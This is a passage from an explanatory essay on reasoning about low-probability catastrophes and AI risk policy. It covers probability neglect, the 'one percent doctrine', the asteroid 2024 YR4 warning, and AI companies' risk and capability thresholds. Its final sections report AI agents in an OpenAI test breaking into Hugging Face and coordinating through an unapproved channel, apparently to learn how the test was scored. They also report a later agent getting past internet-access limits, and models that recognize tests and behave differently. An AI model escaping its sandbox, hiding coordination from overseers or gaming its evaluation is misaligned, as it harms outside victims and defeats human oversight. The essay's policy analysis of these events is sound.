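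Small errors in a probability estimate matter much more when the probability is low. Suppose one health programme is certain to provide 1,000 years of healthy life and another has a 1.5% chance of providing 100,000. The second looks 50% better, but if its real chance of success is 0.5%, it is only half as good as the first. Errors equally likely in either direction would leave the average unchanged, so the second programme would still have the higher expected value. But people who propose long shots usually have reasons to be optimistic about them, and a funder who allows for this might well choose the first.

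Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that leaving out infinite stakes makes the calculation safe. They argue that with billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance seems to justify multiplying spending on prevention many times over and considering drastic measures such as stopping AI development. This fairly describes what the numbers imply, since the restriction that halved the risk of extinction had a threshold of one in 80,000. But their objection here is to the evidence behind the 1%, and giving up expected-value reasoning wouldn't improve that evidence.

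### How people respond to frightening outcomes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of the same name. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is.

One experiment he relied on is in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it.

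| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payment to avoid losing money rose 18-fold as the loss became nearly certain, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

Sunstein ran a small experiment asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, the median amount they would pay was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. With the gruesome description, the median was $100 for both risks.

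These were imaginary payments for small personal risks, so they don't show how officials would choose an AI policy. People might also reasonably pay something to avoid the dread of waiting for a shock, and the dread may be much the same whatever the probability. But the experiments suggest asking anyone who proposes to halt AI development because of a 10% estimate whether they would propose the same halt at 0.1%. If they would, they should be able to show that 0.1% is also above the threshold.

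People can also underestimate unlikely catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people without much quantitative training tend to put very small numbers into categories such as "insignificantly small". An official who does this might dismiss a 0.1% risk of losing $10 trillion, although the expected loss is $10 billion. The same official can therefore give a risk too much weight because of a vivid story or too little because of an unfamiliar number, depending on which comes first.

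### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, officials briefed US Vice President Dick Cheney on Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

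A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism was an excellent reason to investigate. The government could question the scientists and trace their contacts, which would be a small burden compared with the damage a bomb would do. But Cheney's rule applied to the whole response, including actions that make sense only if the threat is real.

In the worked example, a government that treated a 1% risk as certain would expect the restriction to save $5 trillion and would adopt it, even though the policy would lose $450 billion on average.

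The rule also makes further investigation pointless, because any probability from 1% to 100% calls for the same response. A government that followed the rule consistently would also contradict itself, because there is often at least a 1% chance that a drastic response will itself lead to disaster, and the government would have to treat that disaster as certain too.

Suskind argues that the same attitude shaped the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. After the invasion, inspectors found none of the chemical and biological weapons stockpiles that the US government had said Iraq held. Iraq isn't a clean test of the doctrine, because the government had other motives and told the public that the evidence pointed to a probability far above 1%. But it does show another danger, which is that officials who have decided to act as if something is certain have little reason to keep telling the public, or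 one another, that it is unlikely.

### Whether AI takes attention from likelier harms

Harford complains that the people selling AI have distracted everyone from nuclear war, terrorism, fascism, financial collapse, climate change and pandemics. He thinks the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are worrying about something else.

Forecasts he quotes in the same article give his complaint mixed support. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then at less than 5%, so other causes would have to account for at least 3.5 percentage points. On these numbers, it would be reasonable to give AI a large share of the attention but a mistake to forget pandemics and nuclear war.

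Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about harms within AI policy. In the preface to their reissued AI as Normal Technology essay, they write that the culture of exchanging p(doom) estimates puts superintelligence at the centre of AI safety and works against a broader idea of the field. In their follow-up essay, rather than a small safety movement, they favour a "big tent" in which people who doubt that superintelligence is coming could still work on the dangers they accept.

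There are plenty of such dangers. In their follow-up to "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say that cybersecurity experts rarely study attacks that could take down most of the internet for a long time. The insurance market Lloyd's doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Other harms build up slowly, such as the decline of journalism, which chatbots speed up by sending far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did.

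Attention to superintelligence could also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI's contribution to biological weapons as a problem of AI alignment, because they think AI makes existing dangers worse. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would help against a pathogen whether a terrorist designed it with AI, a laboratory leaked it, or it came from a bat. If a government spent all its money on aligning AI models, it would protect people against only the first of these.

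But Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also suggest that governments neglect such dangers for other reasons. Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended better preparation for pandemics, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main cause is that voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. Much of this neglect came before p(doom) was a public topic, so talk of extinction by AI can't have caused it.

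The same is true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor report that these and similar hacks got orders of magnitude less media attention than Coxon's resignation and predictions. However, coverage was already thin in the summer, before Coxon resigned in September. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's warning may even have led some readers to learn of the hack.

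The wider public doesn't seem preoccupied with AI either. Many people express concern about it when asked, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect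 the results.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The third study used the same measures as the first two.

| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Result in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
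| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two results for existential harm and the +0.18 were statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should have been consistently negative. The only negative result, −0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

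This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about bias, misinformation or job losses. It doesn't show what happens after months of such headlines, or when stories compete for the same front page. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from a website that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Their article focuses on AI's own risks, so it doesn't test Harford's worry about nuclear war and climate change.

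People can rate every risk as more worrying than before, but when a budget is fixed, spending more on one risk leaves less for the others. Suppose that a regulator spends $100 million a year on AI's present harms. The legislature then adds $20 million because of fears of extinction, and the regulator spends $40 million on catastrophes. Spending on present harms falls to $80 million, even if everyone is as worried about them as before. If the legislature had added $50 million instead, spending on present harms would have risen to $110 million. To find out whether attention to extinction has reduced work on present harms, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and enforcement before and after the surge of interest in extinction.

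Legislative time is harder to expand than money. A committee with 40 days for hearings that uses 10 of them on extinction has 30 left for everything else. Those 10 days might produce a law on testing that also reduces ordinary harms, or they might produce nothing, so the number of hearings alone isn't enough to determine whether attention to extinction distorts priorities.

A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which individuals lose interest in present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

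Price thinks people don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because good regulation has to deal with both and decisions about today's AI may limit what people can do later. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He accepts that time and money are limited, and suggests that people working on the two kinds of harm plan together. Joint planning would help most with measures that serve both purposes, such as incident reporting, but it wouldn't help much in deciding whether to spend the next $10 million on preventing fraud or on reducing risks from superintelligence.

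### A hundred unlikely scenarios

The monitor in the worked example was useless at a starting probability of 0.1%, because an alarm raised the probability of catastrophe to only 1.6%. A government that took every frightening story seriously would have many such monitors.

Suppose the government watches for 100 independent scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance of developing. Each monitor again catches 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The government should expect 100 × 0.1% × 80% = 0.08 true alarms and 100 × 99.9% × 5% ≈ 5 false alarms, or about 62 false alarms for every true one. It has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one false alarm and having to decide whether to act on it. If it imposed a $0.5 trillion restriction after each alarm, it would lose about $2.1 trillion on average.

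Several changes would help. The government could follow every alarm with a second, independent test of the same quality. It could also watch only the most likely scenarios. If ten of them had a 0.9% chance each and the other 90 about 0.01% each, the total risk would be almost the same, and the top ten would account for about nine-tenths of it. Or it could use one monitor for many scenarios by looking for an early step they share, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers. In the table, five such monitors are assumed to cover 20 scenarios each.

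| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for each of 100 scenarios | 0.08 | 5 | 1.6% |
| The same, with a second test after each alarm | 0.064 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Monitors for the ten likeliest scenarios only | 0.072 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Five shared monitors | 0.08 | 0.25 | 24% |

All three changes raise an alarm's chance of being true above the restriction's 10% threshold. With the second test, the system is worth about $163 billion before running costs, so each of the 100 monitors has to cost less than about $1.6 billion.

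Each method has a weakness. The second test is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A blind spot in a shared monitor leaves all 20 scenarios unwatched. The monitor's alarm also doesn't show which scenario is developing, so the response has to work against all of them. Ranking requires probability estimates good enough to tell 0.9% from 0.01%, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make them for the most extreme scenarios.

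Ranking also tends to select overestimates. Suppose that all 100 scenarios really have a 0.1% chance, but analysts overstate ten of them tenfold. Those ten will be at the top of the list at 1%, above the 0.7% at which a monitor seems worthwhile, even though their true chance is well below it. A fresh estimate by people who haven't seen the first would catch some of these errors before the government spent any money.

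The government also needs a way to stop funding work on a scenario. When a monitor finds nothing, a starting probability of 0.1% falls to about 0.02%, and after a second independent clean result it falls to about 0.004%. Funding for a scenario could therefore expire on a set date unless someone presents new evidence. New AI models might justify renewing it, since clean results from older models are weak evidence about what newer ones can do. Carpenter and colleagues derive a similar rule for imagining catastrophes. Analysts should keep working on a type of risk until another round is unlikely to be worth the resources, and they can resume later if circumstances change.

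Dismissing unlikely scenarios one at a time can miss a good reason for action, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The 100 scenarios produce 0.1 catastrophes on average, with an expected loss of $1 trillion. No single scenario comes close to justifying the $0.5 trillion restriction, but if one restriction halved all 100 risks, it would reduce the expected loss by $0.5 trillion, which equals its cost.

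Adding up the risks also adds up the errors in their estimates. If analysts overstate ten of the 100 risks tenfold, the expected number of catastrophes appears to be 0.19 and the restriction seems to be worth nearly twice its cost. Carpenter and colleagues use "red line event" for a catastrophe whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the use of AI. In their model, exaggerating a single scenario can trigger an unnecessary ban, a mistake that someone who had never imagined the scenario would avoid. This is more likely early in the process, when there are few other estimates to balance the exaggerated one.

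The underwriters can guard against such mistakes only by becoming more sceptical as the claimed disaster gets bigger. If a writer makes a story ten times as destructive, the underwriters have to cut its probability to a tenth or less to keep the expected loss from rising. Pascal needed the same rule to deal with the mugger. If the underwriters give every story at least a 0.1% chance because nobody can rule it out, a writer can justify any restriction by making the disaster worse.

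## How rules that act on low probabilities have worked in practice

In December 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to cause blast damage on the ground. A month later it became the first asteroid to set off an international warning under rules that space agencies had agreed in advance.

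### The asteroid 2024 YR4

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies plan how to deal with dangerous asteroids, set out its rules in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018). The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and orbit specialists, has to warn governments when an object more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG should start planning space missions at the same probability if the object is more than 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years. Emergency planning on the ground should start at a 10% chance if the object is more than 20 metres wide and could hit within 20 years.

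Space missions come first because they can take decades to prepare. Planners on the ground also need to know which strip of the Earth is at risk, and astronomers can't tell them until they know the orbit fairly well. SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late, and as a number that people and governments can understand. It gives no calculation of costs and losses.

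The table follows the estimates in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | Three orbit centres compared their calculations |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warned the United Nations, which told its member states |
| 3–6 February | Above 1% | Space agencies decided to keep watching |
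| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers kept observing |
| 19 February | 1.5% | NASA halved its estimate after a night of new data |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN kept checking before it gave the all-clear |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

The estimate rose before it fell because astronomers work out the range of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact, then calculate how much of that range Earth takes up. Suppose the range is a line a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Earth is about 12,756 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1.3% of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost zero.

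Better data can raise the estimated probability of an impact even when the asteroid is going to miss. According to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), precise measurements from its telescope in January helped to push the probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 above 1%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes how observations from the same telescope halved the European estimate a month later.

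A sound estimate of 1.2% already allows for the chance that it will rise. If the next estimate could only be 3.1% or zero, the chance of a rise would be about 39%, since 39% of 3.1% is 1.2%. One reader instead commented on the European Space Agency's blog (ESA, 2025) that the probability would pass 50% by 2032 if it kept growing at the same rate. On 4 February, the specialists in IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025) thought it would probably drop below 0.1%.

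Astronomers responded mostly by gathering more information. They searched old images for the asteroid, asked for time on the largest telescopes in case they needed it, and applied to measure the asteroid's size with the James Webb Space Telescope. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records the agencies' decision that it was too early for immediate action. The asteroid had passed the 1% threshold, but nobody knew whether it was more than 50 metres wide, so the rule left the agencies some room for judgment despite its exact numbers.

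Waiting did little harm because the possible impact was almost eight years away, but the agencies couldn't wait indefinitely. The asteroid was due to fade from view in April 2025 and stay out of sight until 2028. SMPAG therefore planned to meet again around the end of April and recommend further action if the probability was still above 1%. The meeting records don't include a total cost. The agencies used staff and telescope time that could have gone to other work, but they didn't build a spacecraft or evacuate anyone.

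The warning was a false alarm, as nearly 99 in 100 warnings issued at a probability of 1.3% should be. That does not count against the rule, because the warning required only more observation and some planning.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most people assumed they would have to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit, but astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb could observe it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that these observations cut the uncertainty about its path by a factor of more than 30. It should miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres.

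### What AI lacks

Astronomers all accept the same model of gravity, and their estimates of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth were close. At the peak, NASA's estimate was 3.1% and ESA's was 2.8%. Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differ much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was still 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% after eight weeks.

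The agencies also knew when the asteroid might hit and when they would lose sight of it, so they could work out how long it was safe to wait. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, if it ever did, so a government can't tell whether it is safe to spend another year on testing.

More observations of the asteroid were also almost certain to settle the question, but more testing may not do that for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks. The participants worried that models now get nearly full marks on many tests, and that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Observing an asteroid, by contrast, doesn't affect its path. Developers also keep releasing new models, so even a reliable result soon applies only to an older one.

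### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly tied their safety rules to what a model can do, because they lack a trusted way to calculate the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might require that a new model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold requires the company to add safeguards once a model has a certain ability, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ training operations in the EU's AI Act, identify models for closer inspection.

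Other dangerous industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

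For an accident that kills 1,000 people, these limits on yearly probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

A risk threshold still has two advantages. It lets a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units. And if the company sets the limit before it sees the results, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company can still produce a low estimate, and with so little data, outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds, since a company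 can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate deaths.

The trouble with this advice is that a more capable model doesn't always add more risk. A model that could help a terrorist adds little risk if no terrorist can get access to it, while a slightly weaker model that anyone can download might add a lot. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often leave out outside factors such as access.

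They also point out that small increases in risk can accumulate when companies judge each model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's, as many do. If a company accepts any model that adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, ten models in a row that each add 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would raise that chance by two points.

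Researchers have tried to get from abilities to harm by modelling the steps in between. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the danger.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.
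3. Estimate these numbers for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each number.
6. Combine the results.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, which adds up to $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, their attempts to 20 and their success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $90 million. Each change is at most a doubling, but together they multiply the damage by 4.5. A test that measures only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

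The experts give a range for each number. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from the ranges and counts how often the damage exceeds a given amount. This gives a probability that a company or regulator can compare with a risk threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check the results against. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

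Jackson and colleagues report further problems from a workshop. Most models treat their numbers as independent, though a more capable AI could raise several at once. Five numbers form ten pairs that might move together, and ten numbers form 45. If analysts ignore these links, they can badly underestimate the chance of an extreme loss. Testing a model on past attacks is also hard, because records of the damage differ widely between sources. And as more attackers use AI, it gets harder to know what they would have done without it.

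Some of the same researchers propose a Bayesian network instead in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). This is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. But it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, and experts have to supply many more probabilities.

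Most companies still state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers, which two reasonable testers could interpret very differently. Magic, a smaller AI company, is more exact. One of its tests is whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding a previously unknown software flaw by at least a factor of ten.

### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

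Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the test results are often unclear. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous enough to need them, though they hadn't concluded that it was.

Anthropic did this first, when it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wrote that it had not determined whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but could no longer clearly rule it out. In one of its trials, people with access to the model wrote weapons plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic added filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests and made the model harder to steal.

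These precautions had fairly small drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had found that filters of this kind added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. The company could also remove the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still rated the system "High" in biology and added monitoring and filters.

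Later evidence on these two decisions is mixed. In a randomized laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, novices who used AI were not significantly more likely to complete a set of biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only novices, so it couldn't show how much the models would help someone with more training.

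In February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, its first precautionary "High" rating for cyberattacks. According to the definitions Jackson and colleagues reproduce, a "High" model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. A "Critical" model could do this against hardened targets without human help, for example by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

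OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards. The company's later models were more capable, and one was rated "Critical" within seven months. OpenAI therefore had some practice with the safeguards before it needed them more, although the later rating doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached "High".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach a "Critical" rating. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

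This time, later tests supported the precaution. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

Saying that one "cannot rule out" an outcome is a very weak claim about its probability. In evidence theory, it would mean only that the outcome's plausibility is above zero. As with the smoke alarm and the rewiring, this doubt can justify filters that have little downside without justifying a delay that has a large one.

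The phrase also partly describes the tests. A company can rule out a dangerous ability when its model fails an easy test, but once models pass all the easy tests, the company needs harder ones to rule anything out. Without them, it will give the same warning about every later model, and people will learn nothing from it, though the safeguards might still be worth keeping.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

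OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. People had anticipated much of this in general terms. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues mentioned that AI systems might escape human control and cause harm on their own, though they called this "more speculative" than misuse by criminals. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" described a model that could plan and carry out attacks by itself. OpenAI had also put the agents in a supposedly isolated environment because it knew they might do damage outside it.

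Anticipating the danger didn't lead to a timely warning. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test.

The agents had left plenty of evidence. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. A monitor that looked only for an AI trying to seize power could have missed them.

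Nine days was soon enough for OpenAI to contain the agents and investigate because the attack did limited harm. The same delay would be too long for an attack that did its worst damage in the first few hours.

OpenAI did treat the incident as a warning about later systems, and it responded with reversible restrictions. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

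The fixes were incomplete, however. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI responded faster this time, but an agent had again got past its restrictions before anyone stopped it.

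### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Three centres separately calculated the asteroid's impact probability, and IAWN waited until all three agreed that it was above 1%. None of them stood to gain from a low estimate. AI companies write their own thresholds, choose most of the tests and decide what the results mean, and a high risk rating can delay a product worth billions.

In the four precautionary ratings, the companies chose the more cautious answer, which counts against the view that they will always find a way to call their models safe. But these are the cases where they added safeguards. To judge the companies fairly, an outsider would also need to see the cases where they decided they could rule out a danger, and the evidence they had at the time.

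The companies can also change the rules. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that a pause by Anthropic might remove very little of the risk if other companies would carry on regardless, so its decision threshold would be very high. But a company is most tempted to neglect safeguards in a close race, so the pledge now lapses when outsiders have most reason to want it. Although Koessler and colleagues count setting a limit in advance as one of the main benefits of a threshold, this doesn't help much if the company can change the limit once it is close to reaching it.

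Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits, but governments have so far left most of the work to the companies. Jackson and colleagues explain that a California law, SB 53, requires developers to set thresholds for risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. Outsiders can then see when a company loosens its rules, but the company still assesses its own models.
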